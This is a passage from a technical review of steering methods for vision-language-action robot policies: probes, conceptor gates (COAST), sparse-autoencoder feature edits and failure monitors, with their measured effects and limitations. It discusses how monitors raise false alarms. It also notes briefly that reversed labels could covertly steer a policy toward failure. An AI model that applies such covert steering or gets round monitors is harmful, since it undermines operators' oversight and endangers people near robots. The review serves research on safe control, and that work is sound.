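| White mug's closeness to plate | −11.3 mm | +11.9 mm |
| Yellow-and-white mug's closeness to plate | +3.5 mm | +12.2 mm |
| Gripper's closeness to white mug | 0.0 mm | +8.9 mm |
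| Gripper's closeness to yellow-and-white mug | +2.9 mm | +9.3 mm |

The ordinary direction moved four of the seven quantities the wrong way. The direction through the action head raised all seven, and the effect grew steadily with steering strength in 138 of 140 states. This direction depends on the current state, so the software has to recompute it each time the policy runs.

These results apply most directly to observers of the robot's state. An observer trained on the next action estimates something closer to what the arm will do, which may be why the corrections on π0.5 worked. Jeong and colleagues also tested only one task on one model, and they did not try to enforce a limit. Adding their direction for 2.4 seconds brought the gripper to 9 cm from the white mug instead of 11.8 cm, and subtracting it left the gripper 20 cm away. Steering towards the yellow-and-white mug bent the arm's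 path, but the arm still headed for the white one.

A quantity can even be readable yet have little influence on the robot's choice, as with the requested target in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. *Encoded but Not in Control* reports that when the instruction was changed to name a different object in the same scene, π0.5 still went for the original object in 86.5% of simulated rollouts and for the named one in 13.0%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 96.5% and 1.3%. On physical arms, π0.5 went for the named object in 10.8% of rollouts and GR00T N1.7 in 4.2%. Correcting a reading of which object comes next might therefore not change what the robot picks up.

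Buurmeijer and colleagues tested the causal link by pushing the activations at one layer at a time and recording how the action changed. In π0.5, the gripper's rotation and opening changed smoothly as the push grew. In OpenVLA, the rotation did not respond reliably, and the opening's response was less orderly than in π0.5. This test matters more for safety than the observer's accuracy, and an engineer would have to repeat it for every quantity with a limit.

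Later layers can undo the edit, because each one still has access to the camera image and can add the original value back. If the correction lowers the reading by 2 at layer 9 and layer 12 adds 1.5, most of the correction is gone before the network produces an action. Cheng and Amo Alonso first wrote the problem as finding the smallest set of changes across all layers, accounting for each layer's effect on the next. Solving that would have required heavy computation at every forward pass and might still not have given the best solution. They therefore solved the problem for each layer separately, which leaves later layers out of the calculation.

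Reading and correcting at several layers helps because a later correction can fix errors that an earlier one left. Nothing corrects errors that remain after the last corrected layer. In π0.5, an edit after layer 9 also leaves the keys and values of the first nine layers unchanged, so the action expert can still use the original information in them.

Steering keeps the robot within a real limit only if the command covers that limit and the motors carry out the command. A heavy object, a slipping grip or a delay can make the arm's path differ from the one the network commanded. These problems also affect a safety filter, but a filter corrects the command itself, so it doesn't depend on an estimate taken from the activations.

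Limiting each movement does not by itself limit the arm's position. If the observer estimates the next upward movement and the limit is 1 cm, the arm can still rise 15 cm in 15 steps. To keep the gripper below 30 cm, the limit on the next movement must shrink as the arm rises, reaching 2 cm when the gripper is at 28 cm. Setting this limit requires a measurement of the current height, either from the robot's joints or from a second observer with errors of its own. When the policy produces a whole chunk of actions at once, the highest point of the path before the policy runs again must be at most 2 cm above the current height.

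Speed raises a similar difficulty. Buurmeijer and colleagues calculate it as the length of the movement divided by the time it takes. That length is not a linear function of the movements in the three directions, so observers for each direction can't be combined into a linear observer for speed. Using the formula for the smallest correction would require an observer trained on speed itself. Limiting each direction separately would be simpler but less precise, because an arm limited to 10 cm/s in each direction can still reach about 17 cm/s when it moves in all three at once.

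## Steering learned from successful and failed attempts

To use an observer, an engineer has to know which quantity matters and set a limit on it. But when a robot keeps failing to put a mug in a microwave, for example, the cause may be unclear. COAST, a method by Miao and colleagues, needs only a success or failure label for each rollout. It uses the activations from the two groups to build a filter that favours patterns found in the successes but not in the failures, and applies the filter while the robot works.

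### The conceptor

The researchers run the unmodified policy 15 times on a task and record the residual stream after one layer of the action expert. They average it over the action tokens to get one vector per flow step, then sort the vectors into two sets by whether the rollout succeeded or failed.

For each set, they compute a conceptor, a matrix that Herbert Jaeger introduced for an older type of neural network in 2014:

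C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

R is the covariance matrix of the vectors, which describes how much they vary around their mean in each direction. The researchers also call it a correlation matrix. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and a is a width setting called the aperture.

The effect is easiest to see along a single direction. If the activations have variance λ along one of R's principal directions, C multiplies an activation's component in that direction by

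μ = λ / (λ + a⁻²)

With a = 1, a direction with variance 4 gets a multiplier of 4/5 = 0.8, and one with variance 0.25 gets 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The conceptor therefore keeps most of the component in directions where the activations vary a lot and removes most of it where they vary little. Increasing a to 10 raises the multipliers to 0.998 and 0.96, which leaves the activations almost unchanged in both directions. Decreasing a to 0.5 lowers them to 0.5 and 0.06.

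### "Success and not failure"

A conceptor fitted to successes also keeps directions that vary in every rollout, such as those the network needs to move the arm at all. To remove these, Miao and colleagues combine the success conceptor C₊ with the failure conceptor C₋, using a form of logic for matrices. "Not C" is I − C, and "A and B" is (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹. "Success and not failure" is therefore

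C* = (C₊⁻¹ + (I − C₋)⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

If the success and failure conceptors share a principal direction, with multipliers s and f respectively, the combined multiplier along that direction is 1 / (1/s + 1/(1 − f) − 1).

| Variation in this direction | s | f | Combined multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large in successes, small in failures | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Large in both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| Small in both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
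| Small in successes, large in failures | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.11 |

Only the first row keeps a large share. Applying C* at full strength would remove most of the activation, so the software blends it with the identity matrix to form a gate:

M = (1 − β)I + βC*, and h′ = Mh

The steering strength β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, the gate multiplies the first row's component by 0.97 and the last row's by 0.91. In Miao and colleagues' tests, a β of 0.1 or 0.3 worked best in over 90% of cases.

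The gate differs from a steering vector in two ways that matter for safety. First, it multiplies, so it can shrink a component but cannot reverse its sign. A vector can push the arm's representation from "high" towards "low", whereas the gate can only weaken the existing representation. Second, the conceptors don't capture averages. If successes and failures varied in the same way around different means, their conceptors would be identical, and the gate would miss the difference that a difference-of-means vector captures.

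Of the three versions, the global one uses one gate for all flow steps, the per-step one fits a separate gate for each step, and the positive-only one uses C₊ alone.

### Gains in task success

The researchers tested COAST on π0.5, π0-FAST, GR00T N1.5 and Diffusion Policy, which generates movements similarly to π0 but is not a VLA. The simulated tasks came from LIBERO's Long suite, MetaWorld (short tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa, where the kitchen's layout, objects and lighting change in every rollout. They compared COAST with two other methods, adding a difference-of-means vector and steering sparse-autoencoder features. The table gives average task success.

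| Policy and tasks | Unsteered | Difference of means | Sparse autoencoder | COAST, global | COAST, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Long | 43% | 47% | 60% | 76% | 80% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-Long | 62% | 71% | 76% | 84% | 84% |
| π0.5, ten MetaWorld tasks | 69% | 79% | 77% | 94% | 94% |
| π0-FAST, ten MetaWorld tasks | 71% | 71% | 79% | 82% | 79% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 42% | 49% | 55% | 55% |
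| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 62% | 69% | 75% | 71% |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | 36% | 42% | 45% | 46% |

Fine-tuning on the same 15 rollouts lowered success in five of six comparisons, probably because 15 are too few. On a physical arm, π0.5 opened a drawer, closed a microwave and put a toy duck in a cabinet, with 15 trials per task. The average gain was about 40 percentage points on the physical arm and 20 in simulation, according to the abstract in the ICML 2026 listing. The gate added less than 1% to the computing time.

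These gains probably overstate the benefit of steering. Fully trained VLAs rarely fail on MetaWorld and LIBERO, so the researchers used versions from early in fine-tuning, after 5,000 and 2,000 of 30,000 training steps, respectively. Further training would have produced some of the same improvement without steering. The RoboCasa policies were fully trained, and π0.5 gained only 15 points there, compared with 25 on MetaWorld and at least 33 on LIBERO-Long.

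The choice of settings is another problem. Miao and colleagues state that they chose the aperture and strength on the 15 fitting rollouts and then measured success on 30 new ones. But they label some results as the best success rate in a sweep of settings, which covered nine combinations for π0.5 on MetaWorld. If steering did nothing and the true success rate were 50%, the best of nine settings would still average about 63% with 30 rollouts each, and about 69% with 15. They may have used 15, because every COAST success rate they print for π0.5 on LIBERO-Long is a multiple of 1/15, which would be very unlikely with 30 rollouts.

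Selection can't easily explain the whole effect, though. A control that kept the gate's multipliers but applied them along random directions lowered success by 2 points with GR00T N1.5 on RoboCasa and by 3 points with π0.5 on 26 MetaWorld tasks. The real gate raised π0.5's success on those MetaWorld tasks by 22 points.

COAST did less well when another group retested it. In *SteerAct*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline for their own method, testing the positive-only version with two policies on 18 simulated tasks, with 200 rollouts each. Average success changed by −0.6 to +3.0 points, compared with gains of 13 to 20 points for the same version with π0.5 in the original tests. On three physical tasks, average success fell from 31% to 21%, though with 90 trials that drop could be chance. The retest left out the failure conceptor, so it doesn't settle how well the full method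 works.

Miao and colleagues also report that a gate fitted to one task can help with another if the model fails at both in similar ways. However, some of the printed gains are impossible. For example, π0.5 put two groceries away in 80% of rollouts without steering, and the paper lists a 67-point gain from using another task's gate, which would bring the success rate above 100%.

### Avoiding failure and avoiding harm

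All of these results are task success rates. Miao and colleagues do not report collisions or other safety violations, and they judged success on the physical arm strictly by whether the robot finished the task. An attempt in which the robot knocks over a glass but finishes the task therefore counts as a good example.

Steering learned from successful attempts could reinforce harmful behaviour if those attempts include collisions. In one group of Park and colleagues' tasks with moving obstacles, about five out of six of π0.5's successes involved a collision. A success conceptor fitted to those rollouts would mostly describe how the network behaves when it reaches the goal but also collides with something.

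An engineer could label only safe successes as good, but would need many more recordings. In those tests, 15 rollouts would contain only about two safe successes, and on LIBERO, Miao and colleagues left out any task with fewer than three successes. They did not test labeling only safe successes as good.

When an instruction is hazardous, such as putting an aerosol can on a hot stove, the rollouts labeled successful are the dangerous ones, so COAST would help the robot complete such tasks more often. These instructions need a trigger that responds to the hazard rather than to signs of failure, as in SAFE-Dict, which suppresses hazardous concepts.

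If someone swaps the successful and failed rollouts, the same formula can steer the policy toward failure. Miao and colleagues warn that a steered policy would be difficult to recognise from its movements alone. They recommend logging the gates in use and monitoring the robot's commands separately.

### Deciding when to steer

COAST's gate stays on for the whole rollout, so it also changes rollouts that would have succeeded without steering. Suppose a robot would succeed in 86 of 100 rollouts without steering. If steering fixes half of the 14 failures but causes one in ten of the successes to fail, it gains 7 successful rollouts and loses about 9. Applying the same correction only in the 14 rollouts that would otherwise fail would keep the gain and avoid the loss.

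In a robot navigation study by Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, an operator switched steering on after seeing the robot fail, and the success rate rose from 37.2% to 74.4%.

An automatic trigger would have to detect the problem, preferably before the robot drops something. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, looked for a warning signal in OpenVLA's activations. They ran each of five LIBERO-Long tasks 20 times with normal camera images and 20 times with a black rectangle covering part of the image. The rectangle cut the success rate from 57% to 17%.

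At every control step, they recorded the activations of one feed-forward layer. They then trained a logistic probe, which turns a weighted sum of these activations into a score between 0 and 1, to give high scores to the steps shortly before a failure. Software had logged the time of each failure using simple rules that checked, for example, whether the held object had fallen or the gripper was making no progress towards its target. If no rule applied, the failure time was the end of the rollout.

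Mahato and Ren evaluated the scores with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen step from the period before a failure scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary step. For example, if two pre-failure steps score 0.9 and 0.6, and four ordinary steps score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the pre-failure step scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

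| Test on failed rollouts | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe, image partly covered | 0.972 |
| Same probe, camera image shifted about | 0.689 |
| Difference-of-means direction, image partly covered | 0.654 |
| Variation in OpenVLA's actions when the image changes slightly | 0.496 |

The probe learned only from rollouts with the rectangle, so the drop to 0.689 on shifted images suggests that it partly learned signs of that particular disturbance. The researchers also changed the colours of the images, but every rollout succeeded, so there were no failures to detect.

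Even the 0.972 does not measure how well the probe would predict failures in new situations, because the rollouts used for fitting and testing shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The probe may also have learned how far the rollout had progressed. When a failure time is just the end of the rollout, the steps before it are the last ones, so elapsed time alone could identify them. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that the probe may detect task progress, and they describe their result as a separation found in hindsight.

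### Why a high AUROC still allows many false alarms

An AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a working monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Mahato and Ren set theirs at the 95th percentile of the scores in rollouts with normal images, so 5% of the steps in those rollouts were above it by construction. Their figures imply an average length of about 380 steps, so about 19 steps per rollout were above the threshold on average.

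The software started a warning after two such steps in a row, kept it on for three steps and then paused for five. This produced 3.32 warnings per rollout with normal images. The warnings were active only 2.63% of the time, but each one would interrupt the robot.

Some of these warnings may have been correct, because 43 of the 100 rollouts with normal images also failed. But the timing rules allow at most two warnings in the 16 steps counted as the period before a failure. Even if every failed rollout had two, they would account for fewer than one of the 3.32 warnings per rollout on average.

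Most warnings are false because ordinary steps are far more common than pre-failure steps. Every warning in a successful rollout is false, and even a failed rollout can produce more false warnings than correct ones. For example, if a monitor flags 90% of pre-failure steps and 5% of ordinary ones, a failed rollout of 520 steps, with 16 pre-failure steps and 504 ordinary ones, produces about 14 correct warnings and 25 false ones.

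A second measure, AUPRC, shows this problem better. It is roughly the average share of flagged steps that precede a failure, across all thresholds. Random scores would give about 3% in a rollout like the one above. The probe reached 35% with the rectangle, but only 6% on shifted images.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would also miss more failures or catch them later. To raise only one false alarm in every ten successful rollouts of 380 steps, it could flag at most 1 in 3,800 ordinary steps. It is hard to tell from the AUROC how many failures the monitor would still catch at such a strict threshold.

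### A monitor that switches on a correction

In a 2026 Stanford course project, students connected a failure monitor to a steering method. The evidence is weak because it comes from a course report with 10 to 50 rollouts in most conditions, but the project tests the whole process from warning to correction.

The study used SmolVLA, a VLA with 500 million weights. A small network called a risk head read the activations of six layers in the action expert and estimated the probability of failure within the next 30 steps. Steering switched on when this probability reached 0.90 and off after three consecutive steps below 0.55. The gap between the two thresholds keeps steering from switching on and off rapidly. While steering was on, a second network, trained using conceptors, added a small correction to one layer of the action expert.

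The risk head ranked steps well, with a weighted AUROC of about 0.91. When the students added random noise to the robot's actions, steering rescued some rollouts, and they report gains of up to 50 points on individual tasks. With their final thresholds, however, average success over five tasks was 76% with steering and 86% without it. Steering raised success by 10 points on two tasks and lowered it by 20 or 30 on the other three. It switched on in 84% of rollouts, although the unsteered robot failed in only 14%.

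Steering did not prevent failures caused by blurred images or a moved camera. The students attribute this to information lost in the vision encoder, before the action expert receives any input, which a later correction cannot restore. Noise in the actions, they say, enters at the action expert, where the correction can still counteract it. This explanation fits SmolVLA's design, but the students did not test a correction in the vision encoder.

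### Steering that follows the course of the task

Zhou and colleagues trigger steering based on how an activation has changed so far during the rollout. The steering direction stays the same throughout a task, but when the software applies it, how strongly, and whether it adds or subtracts it can change between policy decisions.

The method starts with a sparse autoencoder and 24 labelled rollouts per task. For each feature, it takes groups of three activations over time and records only their order. For example, the values 2, 5 and 3 form the pattern low, high, middle, and so do 20, 50 and 30. Three values have six possible orders, and the share of groups with each order makes up most of the feature's profile. The method then picks the feature whose profiles differ most between successes and failures, relative to how much they vary within successes and within failures.

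During a new rollout, steering starts only if the profile passes two gates. The support gate requires the profile to rest on enough evidence and resemble the recorded rollouts closely enough for a comparison. The failure gate requires it to be closer to the failures than to the successes. The software then tries a range of positive and negative strengths and uses the one it predicts will bring the profile closest to those of the successes.

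Zhou and colleagues tested what each gate contributes on eight simulated tasks from a benchmark called VLABench, using π0.5 and 200 rollouts per task.

| When steering may act | Task success |
|---|---|
| Never | 23.6% |
| At any time | 22.4% |
| After the first 10 decisions | 24.6% |
| After the first 20 decisions | 24.9% |
| When the failure gate is open | 23.1% |
| When the support gate is open | 29.9% |
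| When both gates are open | 36.1% |

Steering did not help without the gates but raised success by more than 12 points with them, using the same feature and the same way of choosing the strength. The exact strength mattered less than the gates. On nine tasks from another benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, success was 69.0% without steering, 77.7% with the full method, and about 76% with the gates and a fixed strength.

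Steering also raised success rates on other tasks, though the gains varied. On nine tasks with a robotic hand, the average rose from 62.3% to 71.9% with π0.5, but only from 23.3% to 26.8% with Fast-WAM, a different type of robot policy. On three physical tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 52.2% of 90 trials with steering and 31.1% without. Steering added 8% to π0.5's computing time per decision.

On the RoboTwin tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 77.7% of rollouts when Zhou and colleagues steered the backbone and in 70.9% when they steered the action expert. On the physical tasks, the rates were 52.2% and 33.3%. These results count against Miao and colleagues' view that the action expert is the better place to steer, at least when steering with a single feature.

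Like COAST, the method learns from labels for task success. Zhou and colleagues did not count collisions. The method's trigger depends on which failures occur in the 24 recorded rollouts, and a dangerous event that happens once in 100 rollouts has only a 21% chance of appearing in them.

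## Sparse-autoencoder features and what changing them does to the task

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features. Single neurons often mix meanings. For example, the top words for the "up" neuron in OpenVLA include "left". Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one thing, such as a bowl or a closing gripper, so that an engineer could strengthen or remove it without changing the rest of the robot's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues steered with a single feature, and Miao and colleagues used such features as a baseline for COAST.

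### Training the autoencoder and editing a feature

The autoencoders in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* have an encoder, a sparsity rule and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, which has one row per feature, and so gives every feature a score. The sparsity rule, TopK, keeps the 64 highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the scores that remain:

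z = TopK(W(h − b))

ĥ = Wᵀz + b

Here z is the list of scores, ĥ is the rebuilt activation and b is a constant vector. Row i of W is the direction of feature i, written dᵢ, so ĥ is b plus the active directions, each multiplied by its score. W has four or eight times as many rows as h has numbers. π0.5's action expert uses 1,024 numbers per token, so eight times as many rows gives 8,192 features, of which 64 are active for any one token.

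Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared difference between h and ĥ, with a small added term that revives features that never become active. Grant and colleagues used 500,000 activations for each autoencoder. The activations are unlabeled, so the features have no names at first. To find the features linked to "bowl", they look for ones that are active often and are much more active in tasks with a bowl than in tasks without one.

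To change feature i, the software multiplies its score by a number α and adds the difference to the activation:

h′ = h + (α − 1)·zᵢ·dᵢ

Scaling a feature's score by α removes the feature at α = 0, leaves it unchanged at α = 1, and makes it 50% stronger at α = 1.5. Unlike a fixed steering vector, this edit is proportional to the feature's score. An inactive feature has a score of zero, so scaling can't introduce a feature that the network isn't already using.

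For example, let h = (3, 1) and b = 0, and suppose three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Their scores are 3, 1 and 2.6. If the sparsity rule keeps only one, the rebuilt activation is (3, 0). Amplifying that feature with α = 1.5 adds (1.5, 0) to the original activation and gives (4.5, 1). Editing the rebuilt activation instead would give (4.5, 0), losing everything the autoencoder failed to capture.

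### Accurate copies that break the policy

Before editing any features, researchers usually replace the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and check whether the robot can still do the task. The robot can fail even when the reconstruction is very close to the original.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, replaced activations in OpenVLA and π0.5 with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the activations, but task success on LIBERO fell from 68.0% to zero. At the last layer, it fell to 34.8%. A small error can move one of OpenVLA's action tokens to a different bin, and later tokens in the command depend on that token. Most failed rollouts ended with the arm standing still. The camera image then stopped changing,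 so nothing prompted the policy to move again.

π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, kept at least 95% success at every layer that Jin and colleagues tried. Grant and colleagues also got 0% from OpenVLA at every layer except the last. They therefore switched to OpenVLA-OFT, the variant with continuous output.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* compares five VLAs and ACT, a small policy that takes no instructions, in more than 420,000 rollouts. An earlier version covered three models and about 25,000 rollouts. Some of the autoencoders were trained on each action token separately and others on the average over all action tokens. The table shows task success on LIBERO, averaged over layers, when the autoencoders' reconstructions replace the original activations and no feature is changed.

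| Model | Unmodified | Copy of each token | Copy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, action expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, action layers | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Averaging activations across π0.5's 50 action tokens ruins its performance because the tokens stand for 50 successive moments. Suppose the token for an early action holds (1, 0), meaning "approach", and the token for a late one holds (0, 1), meaning "close the gripper". If both tokens receive the average, (0.5, 0.5), the later layers no longer receive the information about when to approach and when to close. The averaged autoencoders for π0.5 had a reconstruction error of at most 5%, so the problem didn't show up in the usual measure of quality.

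The table's averages for X-VLA and GR00T are uncertain. Grant and colleagues say that all their averages come from replacing the full activation. But in a separate check at single settings, full replacement left X-VLA with 3.3% success and GR00T with 2.0%, far below the averages in the table. When they kept the original activation and added only the autoencoder's edit, the rates rose to 100% and 82.0%, and OpenVLA-OFT went from 0% to 73.3%. Much of the damage may therefore come from overwriting the activation, which engineers can avoid by adding only the edit. The check did not include π0.5.

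The number of active features also affects task success. In a smaller test on π0.5, Grant and colleagues allowed 32 or 128 active features per token. With results pooled across two layers and the four LIBERO suites, the policy completed 45% of 240 rollouts with 32 features and 85% with 128, compared with 86% to 88% with no autoencoder. An autoencoder with fewer active features is easier to interpret but leaves out more of the information the policy needs.

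### Removing a single feature

Grant and colleagues then removed features one at a time, across about 15,000 concept-task pairs. In π0.5 and GR00T, removing a feature often either had no effect on the task or made it fail completely.

| Model | Removals with no effect on success | Removals that cost 50 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92% | Under 10% at almost every layer |
| X-VLA | 82% | Under 10% at almost every layer |
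| GR00T N1.5 | 59% | 40% or more at most action layers |
| π0.5 | 54% | 40% or more at most action-expert layers |
| SmolVLA | 28% | Under 10% at almost every action-expert layer |

Removing a feature usually lowered SmolVLA's task performance, but the losses were usually small. OpenVLA-OFT seems to spread each concept over many features, so the others compensate when one is removed. Network size did not predict how sensitive a model was to removal.

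Scaling a feature more strongly produced similar differences between models. A multiplier of −3, which reverses the feature and triples it, lowered success by 84 points on π0.5 and by 6 on OpenVLA-OFT. The same strength can therefore do little harm to one model and make another fail most of its attempts.

To choose which features to remove, Jin and colleagues used software that finds the points where the gripper's path bends, such as the moment before a grasp, and groups similar points within each task. The software then ranks features by how sharply their activation changes at those points. For comparison, the researchers also ranked features by average activation and drew others at random. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when they removed one feature at a time.

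| Where | Change at key moments | High average activation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | −19.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | −0.7 to −2.7 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

In OpenVLA, ranking features by key moments identified influential features that ranking by average activation did not. In π0.5's action expert, the choice of ranking hardly mattered because both identified features whose removal makes the policy collapse. The policy could do without most randomly chosen features there. No single feature in the backbone mattered much, which is consistent with the backbone's indirect effect on movement.

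Removing a feature linked to dangerous movements from the action expert might reduce violations to zero because the arm no longer does anything useful. Partial removal is possible, but the margin is narrow. When Jin and colleagues raised α from 0 to 1 there, success jumped from near zero to normal over a small range of values.

The damage also depends on when the edit is made. On GR00T, Grant and colleagues removed features during only part of the rollout. Removing them early lowered performance by 29.7 points, almost as much as removing them throughout (30.5), while removing them in the middle or late part lowered it by about 14. π0.5 was sensitive while the arm was carrying the object. A trigger that waits until the arm is under way would therefore do less damage on GR00T but might do more on π0.5.

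### Changing how the robot moves and what it picks up

Some edits change the robot's behaviour without making it fail the task. Jin and colleagues tested six features in π0.5's action expert on each of two bowl tasks, with three features chosen by ranking and three at random. On each task, amplifying one of the six by 50% raised the bowl's highest point, by 6.1 cm on average in one and 7.2 cm in the other. The robot succeeded in all 30 rollouts of one task and all 20 of the other. This result is better than the one from the "up" neurons, although the two come from different models.

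One of the two successful features was drawn at random, so the ranking did not help find it. It is also the best of six, and 30 successes in 30 rollouts don't rule out a 9% failure rate. Jin and colleagues found a feature that raises the bowl in one task, but they did not show that it controls height in general.

In tests on a physical arm, researchers scaled features while π0.5 followed instructions to approach a red or yellow bag of chips. Stronger suppression at layer 17 left the gripper further from the bag of the requested colour. The researchers restricted the range of α in these trials because aggressive edits had caused large, unstable movements, which could hurt someone nearby. They leave safe limits for physical robots to future work.

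In a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, *Controlling Vision-Language-Action Policies Through Sparse Latent Directions*, Khan, Boskov and colleagues tried this earlier with Magma, another VLA, in simulation only. According to Jin and colleagues, Khan's team derived each steering direction from pairs of inputs that call for different actions. The distinctive result, as Grant and colleagues summarise it, is that an autoencoder trained on text could steer the gripper. If that holds more widely, engineers could use the large supply of text to find features, but they would still need to test the link between a text feature and a movement on each robot.

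Steering which object the policy picks, such as the banana instead of the fork, is closer to the forbidden-object constraint. Grant and colleagues report that Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, steered π0.5's choice of object on a physical arm, but with an empty instruction. Grant and colleagues ran a similar test in simulation, replacing the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. Steering with a direction built from 32 features in π0.5's backbone made the policy complete the chosen task in 64 of 150 rollouts, compared with 12 with the filler alone and 139 with the real instruction. A direction computed without an autoencoder at the same layer led to 74 successes. The autoencoder therefore kept most of the steering effect but did not improve on the simpler method.

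Neither test shows that an edit can override an instruction, which a safety correction often has to do because the user may have asked for the wrong object.

### Features with several numbers

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) tests this harder case, with a different kind of feature. An ordinary feature has one direction and one score, but many things a robot must represent, such as the gripper's position, need several numbers. Suppose the network stores the direction of an object as a point on a circle. An ordinary autoencoder would need several features, each covering one arc, and an engineer would have to discover that they belong together. The alternative is a block of directions that the software switches on or off together:

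ĥ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + …

Each z is a short list of scores, and each D is a matrix with one direction per row (the constant b is omitted). A block with two scores can represent every point on the circle. Most of the paper's blocks have three scores. With one score per block, the method becomes an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

For a fair comparison, the researchers trained both kinds on about 52 million activations from 45,344 recorded episodes, roughly a hundred times as many activations as Grant and colleagues used per autoencoder. They then told the robot to put one object in a basket and tried to redirect it to another by editing the features of the noun in the instruction. The pairs were apple and banana, bowl and cable, and mouse and towel. They tested each method in 60 trials with random object positions.

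| Result | Ordinary features | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Went for the other object | 88.3% | 100% |
| Grasped it | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| Put it in the basket | 75.0% | 93.3% |
| Features changed, on average | 2.5 | 2.3 |

An 18-point gap in task completion is larger than chance would usually produce with 60 trials per condition. Editing about two features overrode the instruction, whereas Jin and colleagues saw almost no effect from changing single features in π0.5's backbone. These edits acted only on the noun token and used features selected because they redirect the arm, which may explain much of the difference.

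Blocks did worse than ordinary features in one test, where the researchers edited the image tokens to change where the robot perceived the objects and examined only the first predicted movements. On new scenes, ordinary features reproduced 97.3% of the effect of copying in the full activations, compared with 84.6% for blocks, but the ordinary method changed 36 features on average and the block method 20. The researchers did not run this edit through whole rollouts, because it would have to follow the image regions as the camera view changes. They did not count collisions or other violations in any of the tests.

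### General and memorised features

Editing a feature is useful for safety only if the feature means the same thing in a new kitchen as it did in the recordings. Swann and colleagues found features for movements and object meanings, but also features tied to a single memorised training episode.

Swann and colleagues use a classifier to separate general features from memorised ones, based on how many episodes a feature appears in, how often it switches on, how long it stays on, and how strong it is. For example, a feature that switches on briefly before the grasp in 90 of 100 demonstrations is probably general, while one that stays on through most of a single demonstration and is inactive in the other 99 is probably memorised. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses these four statistics and three others to sort features across several models, after people had labelled a sample by hand.

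Swann and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small dataset increases memorisation. Larger datasets produce more general features, and so does knowledge insulation, a training method that stops the action expert's learning from altering the backbone. Engineers usually adapt a VLA to a new robot using few demonstrations, so the policies most in need of correction may have the least reliable features.

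Their main experiments average the activations of images, text and robot state into one vector, as *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* points out. Computing this average doesn't affect the robot unless it is written back into the model, but averaging could hide features that appear in only a few tokens.

Grant and colleagues found a related kind of memorisation without using features. They recorded the action expert's activations at two layers during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene. π0.5 followed the recorded movement in 99.6% of 1,968 rollouts. On a physical arm, they moved the original object by 10 to 15 cm before inserting the recording. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, where it closed on nothing or picked up whatever was there. The inserted activations therefore specified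 a place on the table, independent of the object. Without the insertion, π0.5 reached for the moved object, so the test doesn't show that it ignores its cameras in normal use.

The architectures also differed in how often the recorded movement dominated. It did so in 96.4% of OpenVLA-OFT's rollouts and 99.8% of X-VLA's, but only 57.0% of GR00T's and 52.1% of SmolVLA's. These rates exclude cases that were too close to call. Including them lowers OpenVLA-OFT's rate to 77.9%, while π0.5's stays at 99.6%.

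More demonstrations did not weaken the effect. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 or 1,693 episodes of the same ten tasks, and for each dataset size the robot followed the recorded movement in all 54 rollouts. They expect that more varied data would weaken the effect, which would fit Swann and colleagues' result, but they did not test this.

Editing a general feature to make the robot pour more slowly might also change how it opens a drawer. When Jin and colleagues removed features they had selected on one task, success on other tasks fell by nearly as much, which suggests that the features contribute to movements that all the tasks share. An engineer would prefer a feature that appears in every instance of one behaviour and in nothing else, but training is not guaranteed to produce one.

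One candidate block becomes active when π0.5 recovers from a failed grasp, both in the training data and in new rollouts on a physical robot. In the multi-dimensional featurizer paper, researchers fine-tuned the model again while ignoring the 1.38% of training tokens that the block had marked. They then closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. The average rose from 3.1 to 12.9 seconds according to the paper's table, but from 1.9 to 14.3 according to its text. The robot still completed all 20 ordinary trials. This experiment weakened a useful behavior, but the same procedure could in principle remove a dangerous one. It requires retraining, so it lacks the main convenience of steering.

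### Side effects on other safety behaviour

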